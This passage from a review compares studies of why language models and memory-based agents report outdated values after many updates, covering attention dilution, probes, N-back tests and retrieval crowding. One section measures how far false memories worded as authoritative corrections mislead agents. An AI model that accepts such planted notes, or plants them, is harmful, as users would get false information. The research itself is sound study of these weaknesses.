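With 3 values per category, these 39 models averaged about 94% on both the first value and the last. With 300, they averaged 24.6% on the first and 3% on the last. Humans usually show the reverse pattern, so prediction 6 fails.

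Chattaraj and Raj compared models over the whole range by calculating the area under each accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A perfect score is about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the last, by 69.5 points on average, but the gap varied greatly between models.

| Model | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
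| Claude Opus 4 | 139.6 | 131.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly balanced and had the best last-value score. The other six Claude models in the study also had gaps well below the average. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the bias towards early values to the basic design all these models share, but the Claude results suggest that training or other design choices can remove most of it.

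The layout of the test may have exaggerated the gap. Each sequence began with the 46 first values and then mixed all the updates together. A model could copy the first values from one block at the top, but the last values were scattered among old ones. A fairer version would also put the last values in one block at the end.

Some of the lowest scores are suspicious too. The models o1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, have the same last-value score, 22.0. A model would get this score if it answered everything correctly with 3 values per category and nothing correctly with 10 or more. Since o1 also found the first of 300 values 100% of the time, such a sudden collapse looks more like a fault in producing or reading its answers than like interference. Wang and Sun had a similar problem and could test their reasoning models only up to about 100 updates, because the models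 ran out of room to write. Within that range, reasoning improved last-value accuracy in just one of four pairs of models.

With 200 or more values per category, accuracy on the last value was nearly all or nothing. It could be above 85% in one session and below 5% in another, although only the choice and order of the words had changed. Accuracy on the first value varied much less. An average of 45% on the last value could therefore come from a model that never scores near 45%, and a few successful trials would be weak evidence about the next one.

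Across both questions, more than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty, and all the explicit refusals were on the last-value question. In 42.5% of the last-value errors, the model gave no value for the category, which ordinary software can easily detect. In another 56.1%, it gave an older value from the right category. These errors are more dangerous because an engineer reading "deploying to cedar" would see nothing odd about it.

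### Where the two studies disagree

Wang and Sun found that larger models resist interference better. In their analysis of 30 open models, size class was a clear predictor of resistance and context window length was not, but together they explained only 26% of the variation. Chattaraj and Raj found that size predicted scores on the first value but not on the last, where it explained only 6% of the variation.

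The most likely reason is that Chattaraj and Raj included commercial models whose sizes are secret. They estimated that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano all have 2.5 trillion parameters, even though the names suggest different sizes and the last-value scores were 99.2, 109.1 and 21.0. They also gave GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions a single size. Errors like these would hide a real effect. Many of their models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total overstates how many are in use. Wang and Sun found that such models did no better than ordinary ones of the same total size, and sometimes did worse.

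Among the Llama 3 models, whose sizes are public, the last-value score rises from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, then drops to 57.2 at 405 billion. Size probably helps, but a larger model does not guarantee a higher score.

The studies also differ on how often models invent values. In Wang and Sun's test, this became common at the highest loads. Chattaraj and Raj found invented values in only 0.2% of last-value errors. However, they pooled errors from all loads, which would lower the rate if models invent values mainly at the highest loads, and they counted near-matches separately. They also discarded any session in which they could not extract answers for at least half of the categories, and the models may have failed most completely in those sessions.

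A third disagreement is about which old value comes back. When Chattaraj and Raj gave each category 3 values, wrong answers to the last-value question came mostly from the start of the sequence. Wang and Sun found that at low loads, wrong answers came from just before the current value. Guo and colleagues' results agree with Wang and Sun's, since with two old values in the prompt, all 54 of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors gave the more recent one. The billing agent would deploy to alder, which it left in April, if it returned the earlier value, and to cedar, which it used until October, if it returned the more recent one.

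### Newer models

Recent models do far better on the basic test. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios about things like storage bins and delivery routes, in which an identifier changes up to 256 times over a conversation of 384 exchanges. One control used updates to a different record, and the other replaced the updates with neutral text. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 36 at the highest load.

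| Model | 256 old values | Updates to another record | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 36 | 36 |

GPT-4o's row shows very clear interference. Almost all its answers were wrong after hundreds of updates to the record it was asked about, although the same number of updates to another record did no harm. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prediction 1 fails on this test because the old values had no effect.

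The three stronger models could reason at length before answering, which may account for much of the improvement. With a single sentence of reasoning, GPT-4o still gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases. The number of questions probably matters too. GPT-5 earned only about half of the possible last-value score in Chattaraj and Raj's test, which required 46 answers at once, while here it had to give only one.

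Models also did well at making decisions. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 choose venues, caterers or meeting times after a series of changes to budgets and other requirements. Each model found the best option in at least 88 of 96 cases. The remaining replies were unusable, for example because they broke off early, and no model clearly chose a worse option. On this evidence, a current model that reads four plainly worded, dated billing notes should pick dogwood nearly every time.

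Models continued to struggle with very long prompts containing many similar items at least into early 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares models on MRCR v2, in which a model must return one particular item from a long conversation containing eight similar ones. With prompts of up to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. Their makers have since released stronger models.

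Guo and colleagues did find a task that more recent models often fail. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels or software builds among 16 slots. Each operation swaps the contents of two to four slots, and only some operations count. The model has to say what is in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's replies hit the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents.

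Guo and colleagues present this as a harder form of the same failure, since many of the wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot. That is weak evidence because nearly every item will have been in every slot at some point, with 16 items moving around 16 slots in a log this long, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value. Unlike the October note, the log also never states the answer directly. The model has to calculate it, and one slip along the way is enough to get it wrong. The test shows that models are unreliable at tracking a long chain of changes without writing out the steps, which matters for agents but is a different problem from choosing among notes.

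### Answering with a program

Unlike people in memory experiments, an agent can write a program to find the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models as unreliable at following a variable from one value to the next, and recommends having them write and run Python code. Finding the last entry for "tools" in Wang and Sun's stream takes a few lines of code, which work equally well with 3 values or 400. Guo and colleagues checked the answers in their study with a short program that replays the logs exactly, but they gave the models no way to run code.

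The nearest direct evidence is in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), which stored a long prompt as data that the model could examine only by writing code, instead of putting it in the context window. One test asked questions about pairs of entries in a 32,000-token list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, 43.9 when it had to use code, and 58.0 when the code could also send pieces of the list to another model. Two versions of CodeAct, an agent that could run code but still had the whole list in the window, scored lower, at 24.7 and 28.4, so keeping the list out of the window seems to have helped. Keeping it out was not enough by itself, because the coding agent OpenCode scored 3.1 with the list in its window and only 4.8 with the list in a file.

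Code alone did worse than reading in another test, where the model had to judge the meaning of each entry before counting. GPT-5 scored 44.0 by reading, 36.0 with code alone, and 56.0 with code that could call another model. These tests did not involve outdated values, but code would have the same limit there. A program can find the last line that begins "The billing service deploys to", but it would miss a later message that says "dogwood is gone, use the new machine from now on" and return dogwood every time.

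An agent could avoid the search by storing the current value separately and overwriting it at each change. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), which follows a model through a long series of dependent calculations, predicts that this kind of scratch storage would make models much more robust, but does not test it. Guo and colleagues found slight evidence that it would. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four of their pilot logs, but got all four right when they inserted a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations and left the rest of the log in place.

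## Why a model that can see the current value still reports an old one

GPT-4o answered 33 of 36 questions wrongly after 256 updates, even though the current value was in its context window every time. The errors must therefore arise as the model processes its context. Researchers have proposed two explanations. The current value may get too little of the model's attention, or it may get enough but the model then confuses it with other values.

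### Attention as a weighted average

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the standard calculation. The current token produces a query, and each earlier token produces a key and some content to pass on. The dot product of the query and a key gives a score $s_i$, as in dense retrieval. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights:

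$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the earlier tokens' content. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries and keys.

If a prompt contains the four billing notes and ends with "The billing service deploys to", an attention head that picks out billing's servers will give high scores to alder, birch, cedar and dogwood alike. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the old names always contribute to the head's output. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes proactive interference to this inability to exclude selected entries.

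### Dilution by old values

Suppose dogwood's score exceeds that of each old server by $d$, and there are $n$ old servers with equal scores $s$. Ignoring the rest of the prompt, dogwood's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{s+d}}{e^{s+d}+n\,e^{s}}=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+n}$$

Keeping a 90% share requires $e^d$ to be nine times $n$, so $d=\ln(9n)$.

| Old values $n$ | Share of the current value when $d=3$ | Gap $d$ needed for a 90% share |
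|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 67% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.8 |
| 400 | 5% | 8.2 |

Doubling the number of old values raises the required gap by 0.69, the same amount by which doubling the fan weakens a link in ACT-R.

Models can't widen the gap between attention scores indefinitely. Veličković and colleagues proved that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every token's share of attention must shrink towards zero as the text grows. They also measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each head while two Gemma models read about 4,000 tokens of code. This difference averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, so a typical head could not have kept 90% of its attention on one item against 100 equal competitors. A few heads had much wider ranges, up to 32.7.

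One remedy is to lower the temperature, a number that divides all the scores, to widen the gaps between them. In a card task in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), the temperature that worked best for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tried, up to 364 cards, as the formula predicts. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more such tokens does no harm.

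Dilution explains why updates to another record did not hurt GPT-4o's performance, provided that those updates scored low. It is less consistent with the steady decline as old values accumulate. With $d=3$, going from 10 old values to 20 lowers attention to the current value by 17 points, but going from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 8, whereas Wang and Sun found that accuracy fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling. One conjecture is that averaging over prompts with different gaps might straighten the curve.

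A bigger problem is that dilution alone does not give any old value more attention than the current one. With 400 old values, dogwood's share is 5%, but each old server's is only about 0.24%. A model that reported the name with the largest share would still be right. It would report an old name only if it chose at random in proportion to attention, or if an old name scored higher than dogwood.

### When an old value scores higher

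Guo and colleagues found that when Pythia-160M, a very small open model, answered with an old value, old values scored higher than the current one in two important attention heads. In one head, the current value scored 6.31 below the strongest old value in these cases, compared with 1.86 above it when the model answered correctly. In the other, it scored 0.26 below, compared with 1.70 above.

A more recent value does not necessarily get a higher score. Many models encode position by rotating the keys, which makes the score rise and fall in waves as distance grows. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 tokens. A current value 1 token back outweighs an old one 5 tokens back by about 6 to 1. If both move 5 tokens further away, the old value outweighs the current one by the same ratio. Real attention heads combine many waves and can learn to favour recent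 text, but this method of encoding position does not require them to.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Guo and colleagues compared how attention heads divided attention between old and current values. In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share was 19.4 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

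Both models still contained information about the current value when they reported an old one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to identify the current value. When the models reported an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with at most 6.4% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it.

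Guo and colleagues then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. Adjusting the size of the change for each prompt corrected between 84% and 95% of old-value errors in five models and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. A fixed change worked much less well, correcting only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, a reminder of the current value before the question raised accuracy from 42% to 65%, while redirecting attention raised it to 89%.

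Redirecting attention required knowing in advance which value was current, so it is more a test of cause and effect than a repair. It shows that attention can control the answer, but not that misplaced attention caused the original error. Redirection corrected most of Llama's errors even though Llama's attention had hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

### Why old values stay available

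Models do not seem to replace an old value when they read an update. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave CodeLlama-13B short texts in which objects move between seven boxes. Just before the answer, probes could tell nearly 90% of the time whether an object was in the box that the question asked about. Probes for the location of every mentioned object succeeded less than 30% of the time. The model apparently did not keep track of the boxes' contents as it read, and gathered the information it needed once it reached the question.

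Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, similarly found that after reading that two boxes have exchanged contents, Gemma and Llama models keep the original pairings and work out the effect of the swap when they retrieve the answer. People in Oberauer and Vockenberg's task seem instead to remove most of an old link as they replace it.

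Old values also affect how a model represents the text that follows them. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as who employs a character's creator, after an update had changed the creator. They first blocked attention to the outdated records, then also recalculated the model's representations of the later text without those records. The recalculation raised accuracy from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B. A smaller gain in Llama-3.2-3B could have been chance. In the Qwen models, traces of the old records in the later text therefore still lowered accuracy after direct attention to those records was blocked.

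### Finding the right letter and misreading it

Gong (2026) argues in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* that models usually find the right item but go wrong when they use it. The evidence comes from the N-back task, in which a person sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter $N$ places earlier. In a 2-back task, the last letter of T, R, T is a match. The last letter of R, K, T, R is not a match, because the earlier R is three places back. A matching letter in the wrong place, like that earlier R, is called a lure.

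Gong tested 15 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on sequences of 24 letters. All the models got worse as $N$ grew. At $N=2$, they wrongly answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place off, but to 4% of other non-matches. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, had earlier suggested that attention spreading too thinly might cause such declines.

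Gong tested this on matches that the models missed. The five attention heads that mattered most for the task attended less to the right letter than to one of its neighbours in a median of only 16% of misses at $N=2$, 7% at $N=3$ and 8% at $N=4$. In the other misses, the heads attended to the right letter, but either their output already pointed to the wrong answer or later layers lost the right one.

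The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception, as its attention was not on the right letter in 68% of misses at $N=2$ and 51% at $N=3$. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five heads may be less representative of them. The test also compares attention on the right letter only with attention on its two neighbours, so a head could pass while spreading most of its attention over the rest of the sequence.

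When the models mistook lures for matches, a neighbouring letter, typically the lure, got more attention than the letter $N$ places back in 91% to 96% of cases. Gong argues that the attention heads match the current letter wherever it appeared earlier, and that the error is a failure to reject matches in the wrong position. The models had the information to reject them, since at $N=2$ a probe correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures they had mistaken for matches.

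Gong then changed the models' internal calculations and measured sensitivity, which is zero when a model can't tell matches from non-matches. Without these changes, median sensitivity was 2.57 at $N=1$ and 0.91 at $N=4$. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised it by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about letter identity from every position except the correct one raised it by 0.60, with increases in 42 of 43 combinations of model and $N$. Removing an equally large random part of the models' representations had almost no effect.

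This is good evidence that other letters interfere, but it is less clear where the interference happens. Heads compute their keys from the same representations that Gong altered, so blurring a lure's letter should also make the heads less likely to attend to it. Most of the benefit came from a drop in the median false alarm rate from 23% to 9%, so some of the benefit may come from attention going to the right place. Sharpening could not have helped where a lure already had the highest score, because it would only have given the lure more weight.

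### What small transformers can learn

Gong also trained small transformers, networks with the same basic design as language models, only on N-back. With a single attention layer, sensitivity fell from 2.67 at $N=1$ to 2.15 at $N=6$. Such a network outputs one weighted average of the letters. It has to detect a match through changes in the weights, because an average with fixed weights can't show whether two letters are the same.

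In a two-layer network, the first layer can copy the letter from $N$ places earlier into the current position, and the second can compare it directly with the current letter. Two-layer networks that learned their own position code had a sensitivity between 6.4 and 7.2 for every $N$. Those without a position code did poorly even at $N=1$.

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a two-layer transformer could learn working memory tasks perfectly, while a wide range of pretrained models made errors. The pretrained models stored several items in overlapping form and had to suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. Suppressing some of the information about the items' content improved their performance. When Gong repeated a version of this intervention, the median gain in sensitivity was 0.11.

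The models that Gong tested have 6 to 48 layers, so their basic design does not prevent them from solving short N-back problems. Their training must be a large part of why they fail. A plausible explanation is that counting back an exact number of letters rarely helps a model predict ordinary text, and that a general model needs the same representations for many other tasks. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

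The design of the attention mechanism matters more as the input grows. Veličković and colleagues trained a network to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at those sizes but spread out on larger sets. Training can widen the gap between the right item's score and the others, but with ordinary softmax and bounded scores, the other items will together receive most of the attention once there are enough of them.

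### Which errors each explanation covers

In n-back, the model has to count back to find the right letter, whereas in the tests with overwritten values it has to find the latest update. N-back requires the model to compare letters and answer yes or no, while the billing agent has to copy a server's name. Gong's sequences were also far shorter than Wang and Sun's streams.

An outdated server name is most like a lure, since it matches the question but comes from the wrong point in the sequence. Gong's main finding, that attention is usually on the right item, concerns missed matches and does not apply to outdated names. On lures, attention usually favoured the wrong item, much as it did in Guo and colleagues' tests on Qwen and Pythia. Gong also found that a model can hold the information it needs and still give the wrong answer, which does apply to outdated names.

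| Finding with overwritten values | Likely explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More old values lower accuracy | Dilution, mixing of values, or both | Both predict a decline, but neither has been shown to produce its exact shape |
| The model names an old value of the right variable | The old value gets a higher attention score | Good in Pythia-160M, fair in Qwen2.5-7B, weak in Llama-3.1-8B |
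| Old records interfere even when attention to them is blocked | Their effects remain in later text | Good in two Qwen models |
| Invented values appear at the highest loads | Many values blend together | Conjecture |
| The first value survives better than the last | A bias towards early text | Chattaraj and Raj leave open whether design or training causes it |

Dilution also doesn't explain why Llama 4 Maverick did much worse when the question covered 46 categories instead of two, since each answer faced the same competition. Mixing between categories could explain the drop, but so could difficulty producing a long list of answers.

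### Similar errors in people and models

People also do worse at N-back as $N$ grows, and they fall for lures too. Gong sees a resemblance to theories in which people keep several items in memory and have trouble selecting the right one, as do Xiong and colleagues.

But Gong's own results show that the same pattern can have different causes. One-layer transformers and pretrained models both do worse as $N$ grows. Adding a second layer removes the limit in the one-layer transformers, but the pretrained models already have many layers. A selective state-space model, which does not use softmax attention, also does worse. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found another cause in weak models, whose errors often fit a task with a different $N$, as if they had misunderstood the instructions. In Gong's study, a different $N$ fitted the answers better in only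 14 of 90 cases, so this was not the main problem there.

If networks can produce the same curve in several ways, the curve does not prove that people and models share a mechanism. Guo and colleagues claim only an analogy, and point out that a model has both the earlier and the updated statements in its context while it answers. People and models also differ in whether they recall the first or the last value better, and in how much an instruction to forget helps them.

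## Many stored memories matching the same query

In the experiments so far, the current value was always in the context window. With a memory store, the search may leave out the current value, because it returns only a few records and these can all be old notes. Predictions 1 and 2 therefore need separate tests on the search and on the model that reads the results.

### Competing for three places

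Suppose the search returns three records, and each competing note has a 25% chance of scoring higher than the target, independently of the others. The target gets through if at most two of the $n$ competitors beat it:

$$P(\text{fetched})=\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{n}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{n-i}$$

If the target memory outranks any one competitor 75% of the time, and these comparisons are independent, its chance of ranking in the top three is 68% with 8 competitors and 9% with 20.

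| Competitors | $k=3$, independent | $k=6$, independent | $k=3$, all rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 68% | over 99% | 75% |
| 20 | 9% | 62% | 75% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 4% | 75% |

The last column assumes that either all the competitors beat the target or none do. Real notes fall somewhere between that assumption and independence. The alder, birch and cedar notes share a template, so a question that closely matches one of them closely matches all three. If the agent had recorded the October move as "dogwood now handles invoicing releases", the question "Where does the billing service deploy?" would match the three old notes better than the new one every time. Three such copies do more harm than three independent competitors would, but further copies add no more harm.

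*MemX* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI assistants, reports this kind of crowding in test stores of up to 1,014 records. Without a filter for near-copies, the top five results for questions about procedures were all variants of the same topic. The filter makes room for other topics, but a filter that kept only the best-scoring billing note could easily keep birch.

Raising $k$ helps when the needed memory ranks just below the cutoff. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) traced 18 needed memories that Mem0, a memory product for agents, never returned. Their median rank was 139 out of 291, so recovering half of them would have meant returning almost half the store. Memories ranked that low probably didn't resemble the query much, which is a different problem from being narrowly outranked by similar memories.

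### Four kinds of added memory

*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* separates the number of memories from their relation to the question. It uses 50 travel-planning cases in which something about a traveller's plans, such as food or budget, has changed for good. The experimenters added two, four or eight memories of one kind:

- Matched neutral memories have the same template and length as the others but leave the value in question unchanged.
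- Unrelated memories concern other people or other attributes.
- Repeated history restates the old value.
- Same-slot conflict gives a competing value for the same attribute of the same traveller.

The question, the target memory, its position and the correct answer did not change as other memories were added. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered using three memories retrieved by either BM25 or dense search. With no added memories, plasticity (how often the agent adopts a valid update) was 0.84. The table shows plasticity with eight added memories.

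| Added memories | Lexical retrieval | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched neutral | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Repeated history | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Same-slot conflict | 0.34 | 0.40 |

With lexical retrieval, adding eight unrelated memories reduced the number of correct answers by one out of 50, while adding eight conflicting ones reduced it by 25. Conflicting notes can outscore the target because they contain both the traveller's name and the attribute in the question. A note about someone else's hotel lacks the name and probably the attribute, so it shares too few words with the question to outscore the target.

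These results support predictions 1 and 2. A separate test of store size is also consistent with them for lexical retrieval. As added noise increased the store from 3 memories to 135, plasticity went from 0.52 to 0.53. With dense retrieval, it fell from 0.50 to 0.31 at 90 memories, then rose to 0.38 at 135.

The harm from repeated history levelled off quickly. Lexical plasticity fell to 0.50 after two additions and was still 0.50 after eight, while dense plasticity fell to 0.58, 0.40 and then 0.38. This fits prediction 4, but it may simply be that once near-copies of the old value have filled the three places, adding more can do no further damage.

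The experiment also measured stability, which is whether the agent still gives the traveller's usual choice after a one-off exception. Stability was 0.92 both before and after eight repetitions of history, so the repetitions made the agent worse at accepting updates but no better at ignoring exceptions. Conflicting memories lowered stability to 0.54 with dense retrieval. Since the agent also got worse at keeping the old value when it should have, it was not becoming more cautious about change.

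### Why unrelated notes hurt dense retrieval

In a dense search, the traveller's name is only one influence on a note's embedding, so two notes of the same form on similar topics can have similar embeddings even if they concern different people. Eight unrelated memories pushed the target out of the top three results in 9 of the 50 cases.

The size of the effect depends on the embedding model, which converts each text into numbers. The experimenters tried four such models, each producing 4,096 numbers per text, and measured how much less often the target was retrieved after they added eight entries.

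| Embedding model | Unrelated | Repeated history | Same-slot conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 18 points | 52 points | 46 points |
| E5-Mistral | 32 points | 68 points | 58 points |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 6 points | 32 points | 50 points |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 10 points | 22 points | 42 points |

A long list of numbers can offer less room than it appears to. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, estimated how many independent directions three embedding models really use:

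$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how much the texts vary along direction $i$. $d_{\text{eff}}$ ranges from 1, when the texts vary along only one direction, to the full number of directions, when they vary equally along all of them. It was about 16 for each of three models, which represent a text with 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers. In the smallest model, adding 20 competing texts from the target's own article made retrieval fail completely. The three models' $d_{\text{eff}}$ values may be so similar partly because the choice of texts was narrow, and larger models like those in the table could behave differently.

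Barman and colleagues also simulated 30 days of memories whose scores fell with age. The falling scores alone caused almost no forgetting. Adding 10,000 distractors produced a forgetting curve close to the human one, in line with Underwood's findings on earlier lists.

### Fetching the target and using it

An agent can fail because the search misses the target or because the model reads it and answers wrongly. *Controlled Memory Interference* separates the two:

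$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{target fetched})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{target fetched})$$

The equation holds exactly because the scoring counts every answer given without the target as wrong.

| Eight additions | Target fetched | Correct when fetched | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical, unrelated | 1.00 | 0.820 | 0.82 |
| Lexical, repeated history | 0.66 | 0.758 | 0.50 |
| Lexical, conflict | 0.34 | 1.000 | 0.34 |
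| Dense, unrelated | 0.82 | 0.805 | 0.66 |
| Dense, repeated history | 0.48 | 0.792 | 0.38 |
| Dense, conflict | 0.54 | 0.741 | 0.40 |

When memories conflict, the two searches lead to similar numbers of correct answers, but for different reasons. The lexical search retrieved the target in 17 cases, and the model answered all of them correctly. In the other 33, the model received only competing values, so a better model could not have helped. The dense search retrieved the target in 27 cases, always alongside a competing memory, and the model answered 7 of those incorrectly.

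The model may have scored perfectly on the 17 cases because the target's wording stood out in them, which would have helped both the search and the model. The score therefore does not mean that the model handles conflict perfectly. The study presents these conditional figures as descriptive, not causal.

Even with nothing added, 16% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were wrong. That is surprisingly high, since the model almost always found the current value in much longer conversations when it could reason before answering. The experimenters had turned reasoning off for this test.

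### Notes that claim to be corrections

The same study tested how the wording of a false memory affects whether the agent accepts it. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the questions using stores of about 24 memories each. In three of the four conditions, the store included one misleading memory. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong value.

| Form of the misleading memory | Lexical | Dense |
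|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary noise | 2% | 0% |
| Recent passing mention | 2% | 0% |
| Lasting update | 23% | 12% |
| Authoritative correction | 26% | 14% |

The study concludes that a false memory's apparent authority matters more than its recency, which has no effect alone. Its results on four other datasets support the claim about authority but not the one about recency. On those datasets, a single recent false value misled the agent in 36% to 47% of cases with lexical retrieval and 6% to 21% with dense retrieval. Calling the false value the latest update usually made these rates much higher, up to 93%.

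An agent can't identify a false correction from its text alone, because genuine corrections use the same words. An agent that distrusted notes worded like "billing now deploys to birch, ignore earlier notes" would also miss the real move to dogwood.

### Four further datasets

The experimenters also adapted cases from PERMA, LongMemEval, HorizonBench and MEME, four collections that test memory for changing facts and preferences. In one case, a user's favourite author changes from Leo Tolstoy to Astrid Lindgren. The store began with two to four memories, and the experimenters added old values for the same attribute until it held 135.

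| Dataset | Fall in plasticity, lexical | Fall in plasticity, dense |
|---|---|---|
| PERMA | 72 points | 4 points |
| LongMemEval | 83 points | 4 points |
| HorizonBench | 94 points | 12 points |
| MEME Tracking | 86 points | 12 points |

Prediction 1 holds again, but dense retrieval now does far better than lexical retrieval, whereas the two did about equally badly under conflict on the travel cases. The study doesn't explain the change. One possible cause is the tie rule, which ranks the memory stored first higher when two have the same score. With only three places for the four tied billing notes, this rule would leave out dogwood. If the adapted datasets contain many statements built from one template, part of the lexical loss may come from the tie rule, and a rule favouring the newest record would remove that part.

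### Training the search to expect interference

The experimenters then trained a small program to choose, for each question, how much weight to give the lexical and dense scores. The program uses signals available at search time, such as the gap in score between the top two records and the number of near-copies in the store. They trained one version on ordinary cases and another on both ordinary cases and cases with conflicting memories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new cases with interference. The last column shows how often the second version ranked the target above every competing memory.

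| Dataset | Ordinary training | With interference cases | Target ranked first among competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 38.6 | 68.6 | 25.7 |
| PERMA | 38.6 | 82.9 | 30.0 |
| LongMemEval | 88.6 | 100.0 | 7.1 |
| HorizonBench | 51.4 | 92.9 | 1.4 |
| MEME Tracking | 31.4 | 92.9 | 60.0 |

Accuracy on cases without interference did not fall. But the program mostly got the target into the top three without ranking it above the old values, so success still depended on the model choosing correctly between them. On the travel cases, the search retrieved the target 98.6% of the time, but the model used it correctly in only about two thirds of cases.

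The gains may also apply in fewer settings than the results suggest. The 70 test cases for each dataset came from just ten scenarios, and each program was trained and tested on the same dataset. A program trained with one embedding model did not improve ranking with three others. On PERMA and HorizonBench, the extra training mainly shifted weight from the lexical score to the dense one, which already handled old values well on those datasets. Switching to dense retrieval might have produced much of the same improvement without training.

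### Histories with dozens of revisions

The memories in those tests were short and mostly artificial. *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses longer histories, including real ones. It has 15,600 questions about four kinds of material: simple stories about people moving objects, long conversations, successive versions of Wikipedia articles, and changes to software projects. Each history contains 86 updates on average. Some questions are about the latest value, some are about an earlier one, and the rest require counting, ordering or combining several updates.

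Average accuracy across seven systems was 27.9%, and the best, MemAgent, reached 33.4%. The systems answered 47.5% of questions about the latest value correctly, but 21.0% of those about earlier values. This gap is weak evidence that new information interferes with memory of old information more than the reverse, because a question about the article "42 edits before the latest version" also requires counting back, which models did badly in the N-back task even with a few letters. Adding dates to the simple stories and their questions removed much of the decline in accuracy for more distant values.

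On the Wikipedia questions, Lee and colleagues separated missing evidence from wrong answers given despite the evidence. Across two search systems and two memory agents, the necessary evidence reached the model in 58.3% of cases. Missing evidence therefore lowered the score by 41.7 points, and wrong answers despite the evidence lowered it by another 25.2. In the equation above, this is roughly $0.58\times0.57=0.33$. The search or the memory agent accounted for more of the loss than the model did, but both stages failed often.

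Giving the model the full history worked best when it fit in the context window. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which has a million-token window, answered over 80% of the questions about single values this way, far more than with any retrieval or memory system. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did poorly with the full history, but its limit was 65,000 tokens and the average history had 138,800. When a retrieval or memory system chose the text, the two models differed by only 1.7% on average. Retrieving more records improved accuracy up to about five records, but made little difference beyond that.

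One result goes against prediction 2. Lee and colleagues inserted extra sentences between the facts of the simple stories, either from novels or in the same style as the facts. The sentences from novels hurt the dense search more, and it tended to fetch them more often. The extra facts never shared both subject and object with an original fact, so they were not direct competitors like those that did so much damage in the travel cases. Still, a different style does not guarantee that a record won't interfere.

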